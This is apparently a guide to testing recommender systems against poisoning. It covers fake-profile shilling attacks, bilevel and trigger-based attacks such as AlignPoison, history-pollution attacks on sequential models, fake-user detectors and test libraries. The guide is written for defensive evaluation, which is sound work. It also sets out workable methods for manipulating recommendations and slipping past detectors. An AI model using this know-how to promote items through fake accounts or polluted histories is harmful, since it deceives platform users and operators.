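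When there are several targets, the hit rate also depends on how a hit is defined. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* uses five targets and counts a hit when a user's list contains at least one of them. If each target reached a different 1% of users, that rule would give a hit rate of 5%, while averaging over targets would give 1%.

More fake data can weaken an attack, so testing only the largest budget may miss the worst case. In *AlignPoison*, doubling the share of fake histories from 0.5% to 1% reduced the effect of one attack on Amazon office products from 11.5 percentage points to 5.0. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, giving each fake user more items helped the attack up to a point and then hurt it. A test should therefore include several budgets up to the limit, and any attacks being compared should have the same budget and the same targets.

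Retraining from scratch gives the fake data the same chance to influence the model as the genuine data. If the tester instead takes a model already trained on clean data and only continues training it for a few rounds, the result depends on the number of rounds. Platforms that update their models this way should test that method separately.

Including the fake users would inflate the results. With one fake user for every five genuine ones, the fakes are a sixth of all accounts. If all of their lists contained the target and no genuine user's list did, the target would appear in 16.7% of all lists.

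Repeated runs need to vary everything the tester chose at random. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* averages results over ten runs with different target items, initial fake users and training seeds. Varying only the training seed would show how unstable the model is, but not whether the result depends on a lucky choice of target.

### The classic profile types

The simplest attacks use a fixed template to create fake users. In a push attack on a site with ratings, every fake user gives the target item the highest score, and the templates differ in how they treat the filler items.

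| Type | Filler items | Ratings given to them | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chosen at random | Scattered around the site's overall average | The average and spread of all ratings |
| Average | Chosen at random | Scattered around each item's own average | The average and spread for each filler item |
| Bandwagon | Some popular items, the rest at random | As in the random attack | Which items are popular, and the overall average |
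| Segment | Items similar to the target, plus others | High for the similar items, low for the others | What the intended audience likes |
| Love/hate | Chosen at random | The lowest score | Only the catalogue |

Suppose ratings on a film site average 3.6 stars, but one film averages 1.8. A fake user in a random attack would typically give that film 4 stars, while one in an average attack would give it 2. The second fake user looks more like a genuine viewer and so becomes a close neighbour of more people. *IndirectAD* notes that love/hate began as a nuke attack, in which the scores are reversed, so the target gets the lowest score and the fillers get the highest.

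Cheng and colleagues define popular items in the bandwagon attack as those with high average ratings, while other researchers usually mean items with many interactions, so a report should include the definition used. On a site that records only clicks and no scores, a random attack and an average attack are the same, and a love/hate attacker has no way to show dislike.

Recipe attacks take almost no computation, so they make a useful first check, but withstanding them may be only weak evidence of robustness. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* found that a random attack with 1% fake users on MovieLens-1M moved the hit rate of a matrix-factorisation model from 6.14% to 6.20%, well within the variation between runs.

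### Attacks that anticipate retraining

A learned attack searches for the fake data that will work best once the recommender has trained on them. This makes it a two-level optimisation, with one problem inside another:

outer problem: choose fake data F to maximise the target's exposure in the model with parameters w*

inner problem: w* = the parameters that minimise the training error on the genuine data plus F

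The budget limits how many fake users F can contain and how many actions each can take. Even within that budget, trying every possible F is impossible. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* estimates the number of options as the number of items raised to the power of the total number of fake clicks. For its MovieLens-1M test, with 3,232 items and 60 fake users who click 38 items each, that number has about 8,000 digits. So researchers start with rough fake users, train a model on them, calculate which changes to their clicks would raise the target's exposure, make those changes and train again.

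Some earlier attacks solved only the outer problem and treated the model's parameters as fixed. According to Cheng and colleagues, this can make estimates of the threat badly wrong, because retraining on the fake data changes the parameters. A tester who uses such an attack should still measure its effect on a fully retrained victim model.

The search needs a model whose parameters the attacker can inspect, and a black-box attacker can't inspect the victim model's. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe the usual solution for sequential models in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*. The attacker trains a surrogate on histories that some users have made public, such as their product reviews, and optimises the fake users against it. The attack must then transfer, meaning that the fake users must also work on the victim model.

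Zhao and colleagues also point out that the two problems conflict. Training moves the items that users like up their lists, while the attack pushes the target up and displaces those items. The resulting loss of accuracy can reveal the attack, so they designed an attack that promotes the target and the users' preferred items together.

Attacks often transfer weakly to models other than the one they were prepared on. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* prepared attacks on a surrogate called WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks, and tested them on five victim models. These were WRMF itself, BPR (matrix factorisation trained to rank clicked items above unclicked ones) and three graph models. RevAdv is an established two-level attack, and the last column adds the paper's own extra step. Figures are top-20 hit rates on MovieLens-1M, in per cent.

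| Victim model | Clean | RevAdv | RevAdv with the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

RevAdv gained 1.29 percentage points on the model it was prepared on, but only 0.39 on BPR, where the reported spread was 0.3 points both with and without the attack. A tester who used only RevAdv might have concluded that BPR was safe. The extra step raised the gain on BPR to 1.40 points.

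The extra step makes the attack less dependent on the details of the surrogate. After training the surrogate, the algorithm shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, then improves the fake users against the shifted model. If the permitted shift is too small, the attack behaves like plain RevAdv, and if it is too large, the shifted model no longer resembles a working recommender.

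*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* also proves that its method limits how much effectiveness an attack can lose in transfer, but the proof assumes that the victim model's parameters are close to the surrogate's. This assumption is strong even for two matrix-factorisation models, because applying the same rotation to all the user and item vectors can change the parameters greatly without changing any prediction. The measured results are therefore better evidence than the proof.

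The choice of surrogate also affects the hit rate. When the researchers prepared RevAdv on LightGCN instead of WRMF, its hit rate rose from 4.91% to 5.32% against LightGCN and fell from 7.43% to 7.03% against WRMF. A low hit rate may therefore mean only that the surrogate was a poor match for the victim. Testers usually have full access to their own model, so they can add a run that uses it as both surrogate and victim to see how much of the apparent robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the model.

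### ShillingREC and the choice of test settings

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues released ShillingREC, a software library for fake-profile tests. Their results show how much the outcome can depend on the test settings. They ran four attacks on click data against four victim models: matrix factorisation (MF), NeuMF, LightGCN and SGL, which adds a second training task to LightGCN. The random and bandwagon attacks build profiles as described above. AUSH uses a neural network to build fake users from samples of genuine ones, and RevAdv is the two-level attack from the transfer experiment.

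There were 20% as many fake users as genuine ones, and each fake user had as many filler items as the data set's average. That is a very large attack, equivalent to 10,000 fake accounts on the kettle seller's marketplace, or twenty times as many as in the example. The library's results are therefore better suited to comparing attacks and models than to estimating realistic risk.

This table gives the target hit rates, in per cent, on CiaoDVD, which has the fewest ratings of the three data sets. The first figure in each cell is for K = 10 and the second is for K = 50.

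| Attack | MF | NeuMF | LightGCN | SGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 2.16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random | 1.08 / 5.19 | 0 / 98.92 | 1.95 / 8.01 | 0 / 0.65 |
| Bandwagon | 0.22 / 3.03 | 96.32 / 97.84 | 6.06 / 14.94 | 0 / 1.08 |
| AUSH | 3.03 / 18.61 | 0 / 98.92 | 8.44 / 21.00 | 0.22 / 0.65 |
| RevAdv | 3.03 / 11.26 | 63.20 / 73.81 | 40.04 / 69.05 | 34.20 / 41.34 |

Under the random attack, NeuMF's hit rate is zero at K = 10 and 98.9% at K = 50, so a test report could call the same model perfectly robust or completely compromised depending on the cutoff. The target's NDCG@50 of 0.182 explains the difference, since it corresponds to a typical position of about 42nd. The attack failed if users see only ten items, but if the platform passes the top 50 to a second model for re-ranking, the target reached that model almost every time.

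The choice of attack matters just as much. At K = 10, the simple bandwagon attack put the target into 96% of NeuMF's lists, while AUSH, a much more complicated method, had no effect. This is an exception to Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that learned attacks are more effective than recipes, which holds in many of their tests. SGL, which they describe as the more robust model, resists the first three attacks well, but RevAdv put the target into 34% of SGL's top-10 lists and only 3% of plain matrix factorisation's.

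Results from one data set may not carry over to another. The AUSH attack put the target item into 51% of LightGCN's top-50 lists on MovieLens-100K and 21% on CiaoDVD. On MovieLens-1M, the item appeared in 1.29% of lists, below the 1.58% measured without an attack.

In half of the sixteen combinations of attack and victim model on MovieLens-1M, the target's top-50 hit rate was lower after the attack than in the clean run. The bandwagon attack, for example, reduced the rate for matrix factorisation from 0.76% to 0.20%. One likely reason is that fake users also promote their filler items, which in the bandwagon attack include items that are already popular. The researchers report no spread between runs, so some of the smaller falls may be due to chance. But a tester who ran only one of these attacks could mistake a failed attack for a robust recommender.

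The results also seem to rest on very few targets. The number of targets was set at 0.5% of the number of fake users, or about one on MovieLens-100K. Every hit rate is a whole multiple of 1/462 for CiaoDVD and of 1/887 for MovieLens-100K, which is the pattern a single target and that many eligible users would produce. If so, NeuMF's jump from 0% to 98.9% reflects one randomly chosen DVD and 457 of 462 users. Another DVD might have ranked 8th or 60th.

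Cheng and colleagues also tested rating prediction, this time with popular items as targets. Even with 20% fake users, NeuMF's RMSE rose by at most 2.2% on MovieLens-1M and 4.7% on CiaoDVD. On MovieLens-100K, the random attack left RMSE unchanged to four decimal places.

### Newer attacks with smaller budgets

Later studies use far fewer fake users. *IndirectAD* limits them to 0.1% or 0.05% of users, or between one and fifteen accounts on its data sets. Its fake users click both the target item and a trigger item, which is easier to promote to the intended audience. As the recommender learns to suggest the trigger item, it also learns to associate it with the target.

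On Amazon book data, an attack against a WRMF recommender raised the target's top-20 hit rate from zero to 1.14% with ten fake users and to 0.38% with five. An earlier attack that promoted the target directly left the rate at zero with either number of fake users. The 1.14% and 0.38% rates are whole multiples of 1/1,050, so they probably represent 12 and 4 people in a group of 1,050. The attack worked best on readers with similar tastes. For a randomly selected audience, the rates were only 0.40% and 0.01%. A handful of accounts can have a measurable effect, but it is small, at about one extra reader per fake account.

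*AlignPoison* instead uses a trigger to control when the promotion appears. It targets generative recommenders, which write out a code for the next item piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. The fake histories end with a popular trigger item followed by the target, so the model learns to recommend the target to people who have just interacted with the trigger. In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a metal hose clamp. For a user who had just bought the caliper, the attack moved the clamp from outside the top 50 recommendations to first place.

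In the test on Amazon's industrial and scientific products, fake histories made up 1% of the training data. Random histories that ended in the target raised the target's top-10 hit rate by 0.1 percentage points. Inserting the trigger before the target increased the gain to 43.3 points, and choosing the preceding items more carefully increased it to 52.4. Recommendation accuracy for histories that didn't end in a trigger stayed stable on both Amazon data sets and fell slightly on a set of short videos.

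These gains apply only to users whose latest item is the trigger. If one user in fifty fits that description, a gain of 52.4 points among them would add about one point to the overall hit rate. The tester therefore has to include likely triggers in the specification and report those users' results separately. An operator also needs to know how common the trigger is, because the 52-point figure alone would make the attack seem to affect more people than it does.

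### Relative and absolute gains

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent improvements in attack strength. On MovieLens-100K, the attack raised the top-10 hit rate of unpopular target items from 0.0018 to 0.040 against a matrix-factorisation recommender. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached about 0.014.

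The new attack multiplied the clean hit rate by 22, a gain of 3.8 percentage points, and did almost three times as well as its closest rival. Out of every 1,000 genuine users, about 40 saw the target instead of 2. The comparison with the rival suggests that tests based on older attacks underestimate what an attacker can do. An operator can use the percentage-point gain to estimate how many more people would see the item. On a platform with ten million users, 3.8 points would be 380,000 people.

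Relative gains are unreliable when the clean rate is close to zero. On another film data set, Tag Genome 2021, Nguyen and colleagues raised the hit rate from 0.0002 to 0.0082 against one victim model. That is a 41-fold increase but a gain of only 0.8 percentage points. The clean rate has a margin of error of 0.0001, so the true multiple could be between about 27 and 82.

The lead over earlier attacks also depends on the comparison. The new attack and two of its rivals rely on language models. When all three used Claude Opus 4.5, the new attack's hit rate was 0.0415 and its rivals' were 0.0352 and 0.0344, so the lead over the closer rival shrank from almost threefold to 18%. The table with these figures omits the data set and the victim model, so they can't be compared directly with the MovieLens-100K results. They suggest that a fair comparison between attacks of this kind has to hold both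 the language model and the budget constant.

### Including a fake-user detector

Many platforms try to remove fake accounts before training, so a realistic test may need to include the detector. The tester adds the fake users to the training data, runs the detector, deletes the accounts it flags, retrains the recommender on the rest and measures the target hit rate as usual. The tester should also run the detector on the clean data and retrain without the accounts it flags, because deleting genuine users can reduce accuracy even without an attack.

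Recall is the share of fake users that the detector catches. A detector that flags every account has a recall of 100%, so the tester also needs the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine users the detector wrongly flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the kettle seller's 500 fake users and wrongly flags 1% of the 50,000 genuine ones. It removes 450 fakes and 500 real customers. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it removes 2,500 real customers to catch the same 450 fakes. Cheng and colleagues warn that detectors tuned for high recall can remove so much genuine data that the recommender performs worse.

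Setting detectors to the same false-positive rate makes their results comparable. *AlignPoison* tests a 2015 detector that traces suspicious behaviour through the links between users and items, adjusting it until it wrongly flags 1% of genuine users. At that setting, the detector caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of fake users, about as many as flagging 1% of accounts at random would catch.

*IndirectAD* tests the same detector but reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake user gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The highest AUC was 0.22. A value that far below 0.5 means that the detector can tell the two groups apart but ranks them the wrong way round, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78. An operator might not know to reverse them, but the low AUC doesn't show that the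 fake users look genuine. A simple check for unusual combinations of items had an AUC of 0.72 at the 0.1% budget without any reversal.

The share of fake accounts in a detection test can also distort the results. For one detector on MovieLens-100K, Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.385, a recall of 0.345 and a precision (the share of flagged accounts that really are fake) of 0.360. If precision and recall refer to the fake users, these figures are consistent only if nearly half of the tested accounts were fake. The detector would also have wrongly flagged about 58% of genuine users, far more than any platform could accept. If only 1% of accounts were fake, the same error rates would give a precision below 1%. A detection test should therefore use the same share of fake users as the attack.

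Detection scores don't show how much promotion remains after the detector removes accounts. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* measures this. A detector based on statistical similarities between users reduced its attack's top-10 hit rate from 1.81% to 1.62% against BPR and from 2.59% to 2.41% against LightGCN. The paper does not report how many fake or genuine accounts the detector removed, so it is unclear whether the detector missed most of the fakes or whether the few that remained were enough to sustain the promotion.

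The labels in all of these tests can be wrong, because public data sets rarely identify which accounts are fake. Researchers treat every original user as genuine and add fake profiles of their own. If the original data already contain bought reviews, a detector that correctly flags the accounts behind them is marked as producing false positives. A detector trained on the added profiles may also learn to recognise only the method used to generate them, and miss the fake accounts that real sellers use.

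### Choosing a test library

Four open-source libraries can save testers from writing the whole procedure. The oldest is RGRecSys, which Ovaisi and colleagues released in 2022. The table is based on their description of RGRecSys and Cheng and colleagues' descriptions of the other three.

| Library | Data | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| RGRecSys (2022) | Depends on the recommender | Attacks, sparse data, altered data, differences between user groups, and differences between training and test data |
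| RecAD (2023) | Mainly ratings | Common attacks and defences |
| ARLib (2023) | Clicks | Attacks and defences for top-K lists |
| ShillingREC (2024) | Ratings and clicks | Attacks on predicted ratings and top-K lists |

RGRecSys has the widest scope, but attacks are only one of the five kinds of robustness it covers. It suits an operator who also wants to know how the recommender copes with ordinary problems, such as users with very little history. RecAD is a reasonable choice for a site with star ratings. The recommender in the kettle seller's marketplace learns largely from clicks and purchases, so ARLib or ShillingREC would fit better. ARLib also includes defences, whereas ShillingREC's published design has modules for data, attacks and recommenders but none for detectors, so a tester would have to add one.

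Cheng and colleagues criticise ARLib for converting attacks designed for ratings into attacks on clicks, which may make them look weaker than they are. Their own click experiments also convert AUSH, which they list as an attack on ratings. With any library, testers should check that each attack suits the type of data. They should also add newer attacks themselves, because all four libraries came out before *IndirectAD*, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* and *AlignPoison*. A test limited to the attacks in the libraries' original releases would leave out the small-budget, transferable and trigger-based attacks.

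## Testing with manipulated browsing histories

A sequential recommender takes a user's history as input each time it generates a list, so testers can try edits to that history without retraining the model. Choosing which edits to try is hard because the possibilities quickly become too numerous for a computer to check. It is also hard to decide which edits could plausibly appear in a real history.

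### From an ordered history to a next-item list

A sequential model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every item in the catalogue. It combines the embeddings of the items in a user's history, in order, into a summary of what the user may want next, then scores every item in the catalogue by how well its embedding matches that summary. The K highest-scoring items form the top-K list. NARM, a recurrent network, processes the history one entry at a time, updating its summary as it goes. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers, which weigh all the entries together according to their content and position.

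In an invented example, a shop's recommender gives each item a two-number embedding, with the first number for outdoor use and the second for kitchen use. The model summarises a user's history as a weighted sum of the last three entries, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from oldest to newest. A user who has viewed a tent (1.0, 0.0), a rucksack (0.9, 0.1) and then a camping stove (0.6, 0.6) has a summary of (0.73, 0.39). To score an item, the model multiplies each of the item's numbers by the matching number in the summary and adds the results. The candidates are a sleeping bag (1.0, 0.1) and a kettle (0.2, 1.0). An attacker who wants to promote the kettle replaces one entry in the history with a teapot (0.1, 1.0).

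| History, oldest first | Summary | Sleeping bag's score | Kettle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, rucksack, stove | 0.73, 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Tent, rucksack, **teapot** | 0.43, 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| **Teapot**, rucksack, stove | 0.64, 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Replacing the newest entry in the browsing history puts the kettle first in the user's recommendations, but replacing the oldest does not. Neither change affects the model's parameters or other users' lists.

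If the platform later trains on the edited history, the model's parameters change, which also changes the recommendations for users whose histories were not edited. Measuring that effect requires retraining the model, as in a fake-profile test. The results with and without retraining should be reported separately because their hit rates usually describe different groups. A target hit rate of 40% on a frozen model refers to 40% of the users whose histories the attacker edited, but after retraining it usually refers to 40% of all genuine users.

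### Running the test on a frozen model

For a model that reads histories in this way, the tester would:

1. Train the model on clean data and freeze its parameters.
2. Choose the users and the target items, and save each user's clean list.
3. Fix the permitted edits: insertions, substitutions or deletions, how many per history, in which positions, and which items may go in.
4. Search for the most damaging permitted edit to each user's history.
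5. Draw random edits of the same kind and number for the same users, several times over.
6. Feed both sets of edited histories to the frozen model and compare the new lists with the clean ones.

Most models use only the latest part of a history, which affects step 5. Users in LastFM, a data set of music listening, have 9,739 plays on average, and researchers usually give the model only the last 50. A random edit anywhere in such a history would fall within those 50 about once in 195 tries, so random edits would look harmless only because the model rarely received them. The tester should therefore make random edits only within the part that the model receives. If all 50 places are full, inserting an entry also removes the oldest one from the model's input.

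Many platforms hide items that a user has already seen or bought. On these platforms, adding the target item to a user's browsing history removes it from that user's recommendations. The test has to apply the same filter, or it will count as successes recommendations that the platform would never show.

### How large the search is

Take a history of 50 entries and a catalogue of 10,000 items. One substitution replaces any of the 50 entries with any of the 9,999 other items:

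50 × 9,999 = 499,950 possibilities

Two substitutions can fall on any of 1,225 pairs of entries, with 9,999 choices for each:

1,225 × 9,999 × 9,999 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ possibilities

A computer that scores 10,000 histories a second would take 50 seconds to check every way of substituting one entry in a user's history. Checking every way of substituting two entries would take about 142 days. There are roughly 510,000 ways to insert one entry, about as many as to substitute one, but only 50 ways to delete one.

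The tester can find the most harmful edit to a browsing history when only one item is substituted. When two are substituted, the tester can report only the most harmful edit the search found, and a better search might find a more harmful one. Only a certified guarantee covers untried edits. The tester can still measure how good the search is by running it on single substitutions, where the most harmful edit is known, and counting how often it finds that edit.

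Strictly limiting which items can replace each entry can make the full search possible again. If each entry has only 20 acceptable substitutes, there are 490,000 ways to make two substitutions (1,225 pairs of entries × 20 × 20).

### Gradient-guided substitutions

A gradient shows how a small change in each input number would alter a chosen output. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients to avoid trying every edit. Its algorithm calculates the gradient of the target's score for every entry in the history and picks the one or two entries with the largest gradients. It then shifts each chosen entry's embedding one step in the direction that favours the target. The shifted embedding rarely matches a real product, so the algorithm replaces the entry with the catalogue item whose embedding points in the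 most similar direction, considering only items close enough to the original entry.

One gradient calculation replaces half a million trials, but it can miss the worst edit because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and swapping one product for another is a large change. The method also assumes a white-box attacker. For untargeted attacks, the algorithm lowers the score of the model's own top prediction, since an attacker would not know what the user will choose next.

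Yue and colleagues tested four models on five data sets, with 15 targets of varied popularity. These are their results for NARM, the model they found most vulnerable. The last column compares the gradient method with SimAlter, an older method that inserts items resembling the target.

| Data set | Average history | Substitutions allowed | Recall@10, clean → untargeted attack | Target hit rate, clean → SimAlter → gradient method |
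|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 9 | 1 | 0.493 → 0.332 | 0.125 → 0.170 → 0.420 |
| MovieLens-1M | 165 | 2 | 0.815 → 0.326 | 0.150 → 0.169 → 0.436 |
| MovieLens-20M | 144 | 1 | 0.940 → 0.892 | 0.157 → 0.165 → 0.223 |
| LastFM | 9,739 | 1 | 0.804 → 0.727 | 0.147 → 0.148 → 0.407 |
| Steam (games) | 13 | 1 | 0.836 → 0.714 | 0.141 → 0.158 → 0.293 |

On MovieLens-1M, changing two entries reduced the model's recall by more than half. That was the only data set where the attacker could make two substitutions, so the table doesn't show whether its users are more exposed or the attacker was just allowed more changes. The study also has no random-edit baseline. SimAlter shows that a plausible but unguided edit has little effect on NARM, but not how much a random swap would reduce recall.

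The hit rates are also almost certainly not shares of real top-10 lists. With 3,416 films in the catalogue, the average film can appear in only 0.3% of such lists (10/3,416), yet the 15 targets start at 15%. The likely explanation is a shortcut common in this literature, which ranks each item against about 100 randomly sampled ones instead of the whole catalogue. An item in a random position would then reach the top 10 about 10% of the time. The figures are good evidence that the gradient method moves the target much further than SimAlter does, but weak evidence of how many people would see it.

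Yue and colleagues also tried two defences. The first replaces some entries during training with random blends of similar items' embeddings, and the second searches for the most harmful blend. Averaged over models and data sets, the random blends reduced the loss of NDCG@10 under untargeted attack by 28.5%, and the harmful blends reduced it by 34.4%. The harmful blends cut promotion by 73.8% for the least popular third of targets but by only 27.0% for the most popular third, which were also the easiest to promote without a defence. Accuracy on clean histories changed little. NARM's average NDCG@10 fell from 0.601 to 0.576, and SASRec's rose slightly.

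### When polluted histories enter the training data

Retraining the model changes which entries in a user's history matter. Oh and colleagues, who found that deleting a single interaction changed every user's list, compared deletions at different points in time on Foursquare, a data set of location check-ins. They measured how similar the lists were before and after each deletion using rank-biased overlap, where 1 means identical lists. For a model called LatentCross, the average overlap was 0.86 after deleting one user's first interaction, 0.93 after deleting a randomly chosen one, and 0.96 after deleting a user's last one.

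This happens because such models learn from interactions in time order, so an early change alters every later adjustment of the parameters. Training also rewards the model only for ranking the actual next item highly, so the order of all the other items can change. In the shop example, by contrast, the newest entry had the most influence. Testers therefore can't assume that the positions that are sensitive in a frozen model will also matter after retraining.

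Retraining also makes the search take far more computation, because each candidate edit needs its own training run. Testing the effect of deleting each interaction in the Foursquare training data would take more than 170,000 runs. CASPER, the method by Oh and colleagues, avoids these runs by counting how many later interactions are linked to each interaction through a chain of shared users and items. The method suits models that learn in time order and may find weaker edits for other models.

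An influence function estimates what retraining would do without doing it. In INFAttack, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, apply this estimate to every catalogue item as a possible addition to the end of each training history:

influence = −(gradient of the target's loss) × (H + λI)⁻¹ × (gradient of the training loss on the edited history − the same gradient on the original)

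The target's loss falls as the model becomes more likely to recommend the target. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters, and λI is a small correction that makes the matrix invertible. Read from right to left, the factors give how the edit would push the parameters, how far they would move, and how that movement would change the target's loss. INFAttack adds the most influential item, then repeats the process if the budget allows another. Choosing one item for one user at a time keeps the search manageable, but it can miss more effective combinations.

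The published selection rule picks the item with the largest influence in either direction, so a search meant to promote the target may pick an item that pushes it down. Promotion lowers the target's loss, so a tester who reuses the formula should keep the sign and choose the most negative value.

*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents CREAT, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which entries of a training history to replace with the target item. The program tries different replacements and learns to repeat those that earn higher rewards. The reward is higher when the entries around the target are unlike it and unlike one another, so that the recommender learns to connect many different interests with the target. CREAT compares 32 attempts at a time and favours those that did better than the group's average. A second training stage adds a penalty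 for moving the history too far from the original.

### Comparison with random edits

Su and colleagues let the attacker alter 10% of training histories, replacing at most two items in each MovieLens history and one in each Beauty history. On MovieLens-1M, that is about 1,200 changed entries out of a million. The table gives top-10 hit rates (%) after retraining for target items of medium popularity. "Random" means the target item plus randomly chosen filler, and the gradient column uses the method of Yue and colleagues.

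| Data set and model | Clean | Random | Gradient | CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 1.74 | 5.60 | 10.27 | 14.28 |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 1.28 | 5.60 | 9.38 | 14.92 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.33 | 1.03 | 6.08 | 15.04 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 26.01 |
| MovieLens-20M, NARM | 2.15 | 20.80 | 19.06 | 30.41 |
| MovieLens-20M, BERT4Rec | 0.46 | 16.34 | 8.72 | 26.28 |

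On MovieLens-20M with NARM, random filler achieved two-thirds of CREAT's gain and beat the gradient method, so most of CREAT's gain there cannot be credited to its search. On Beauty with the same model, random filler achieved only a twentieth of CREAT's gain. The MovieLens model is weak against almost anyone who can write the target into histories, while the Beauty model is weak mainly against an attacker who can choose the places well. The paper reports that CREAT beats the best rival by more than 20% on every measure, but on MovieLens-20M with BERT4Rec, filling in popular items reached 24.31%, which leaves CREAT a lead of 8%.

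Random edits can also leave out the target. Du and colleagues ran INFAttack with random additions in place of the most influential ones. For NARM on MovieLens-1M, the target's rate was 0.140 in the clean run, 0.142 with random additions and 0.467 with the full attack. The clean rates suggest that this study also ranks against a small sample of items. The random additions barely changed the target's rate, while the random filler used by Su and colleagues more than tripled its hit rate on the same data and model. A test should include both kinds, because random edits without the target show ordinary instability, while random edits with it show what an attacker gains just by adding the target to histories.

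Random edits may harm recommendations in general more than a careful push attack does, since an attacker promoting one item has no reason to disturb the others. In the same NARM experiment, accuracy (HR@10 for items that users actually chose) fell from 0.654 to 0.617 under INFAttack, but to 0.516 when the attacker mixed the target with random items.

The deletion experiments by Oh and colleagues also show why a baseline is needed. CASPER lowered LatentCross's overlap to 0.67, compared with 0.93 for a random deletion. For an LSTM, a simpler recurrent network, CASPER lowered it to 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a random deletion. Random deletions already changed the LSTM's lists so much that searching for a more harmful one made almost no difference.

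Du and colleagues' baseline figures for the gradient method on a model called Locker match the 2022 results to the last digit on all five data sets. The 2022 figures came from a frozen model, while INFAttack's came from a model retrained on polluted histories. If Du and colleagues copied the 2022 figures, INFAttack's lead over the gradient method on Locker combines the effects of a better search and retraining.

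Their breakdown by popularity also undercuts the claim that INFAttack works consistently for popular and unpopular items. For SASRec on Beauty, it raised the target NDCG@10 of popular items from 0.246 to 0.998, but that of the least popular fifth only from 0.007 to 0.011. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and data set, the least popular targets stayed below 0.02. CREAT did better with unpopular items, which are usually the ones sellers want to promote. It raised their hit rate on Beauty in BERT4Rec from zero to 20%.

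### Keeping edited histories realistic

Without a realism rule, the most damaging edit may be one that no real history would contain. Yue and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the original item and its substitute. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the shop example, the similarity is 0.77 between the stove and the teapot and 0.10 between the tent and the teapot. The rule would therefore allow the stove-teapot swap, which put the kettle first, and forbid the tent-teapot swap, which did not.

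This rule measures similarity using the victim model's own embeddings. A model with a defence has different embeddings, so the same limit of 0.5 may allow fewer or different substitutes, and part of an apparent improvement in robustness may come from a weaker attacker. The tester can avoid this by using the same list of permitted substitutes for every model, based on outside information such as product categories or records of what people buy together.

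*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that favors adding items that often occur in browsing histories alongside the target, and combines that preference with a gradient calculated on a surrogate model. When the target is a pair of running headphones, the gradient alone selects a smart speaker, while the combined score selects another pair of sports headphones. The score reflects how well the added item fits the target, but not how well it fits the user. For example, sports headphones would still look odd in the history of someone who buys only garden tools.

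The paper also shows why a budget should be stated in absolute numbers. It describes the edits as 1% of the history's length, or 10 entries on MovieLens-1M, but the model takes at most 200 entries as input there, so 10 entries is 5% of the longest history. The 1% does match the share of users attacked, 60 out of 6,040.

Loosening a realism rule adds candidates without removing any. In an exhaustive search, the worst edit can therefore only stay the same or get worse. A guided search offers no such assurance, because it may lose its way among the extra options. Su and colleagues measured the effect by removing CREAT's penalty for changing the history too much:

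| Data set and model | Hit rate with the penalty (%) | Without it (%) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 1.57 | 2.71 | 73% |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 1.86 | 2.12 | 14% |
| Beauty, NARM | 56.33 | 62.91 | 12% |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 68.85 | 74.61 | 8% |

The attack grew stronger in all four cases, but by very different amounts. The rates do not match the paper's main results, where CREAT reached 14.28% on MovieLens-1M with NARM and even the clean rate was 1.74%. The two experiments must differ in their targets or settings, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

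Yue and colleagues report results for only one similarity limit, so it is unclear how much of the remaining resistance comes from the model and how much from the limit. A tester can find out by repeating the search at several limits and with no limit. Checking the limit against genuine histories also helps. People do buy a tent and a teapot in the same week, and a limit that many real histories break will exclude edits that would look ordinary.

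### History pollution on live services

Tests on a frozen model assume that the attacker has already changed the history. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) measured the whole attack on YouTube, Google search and Amazon, using web pages that made a visitor's browser send false activity to those services. All three services have changed a lot since then, so the success rates are out of date, but testers can still learn from the study's design.

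The researchers tried to promote videos from 100 existing channels to new YouTube accounts. For every channel, target videos appeared in the suggestions beside all 114 videos they checked. Among 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 (64%) saw a target beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. Ten volunteers shared their records, which showed that the manipulation tended to work less well on longer histories, though one account with almost 3,500 past views still showed a target nearly 80% of the time. A test that uses only new accounts or short histories will overstate the danger to established users.

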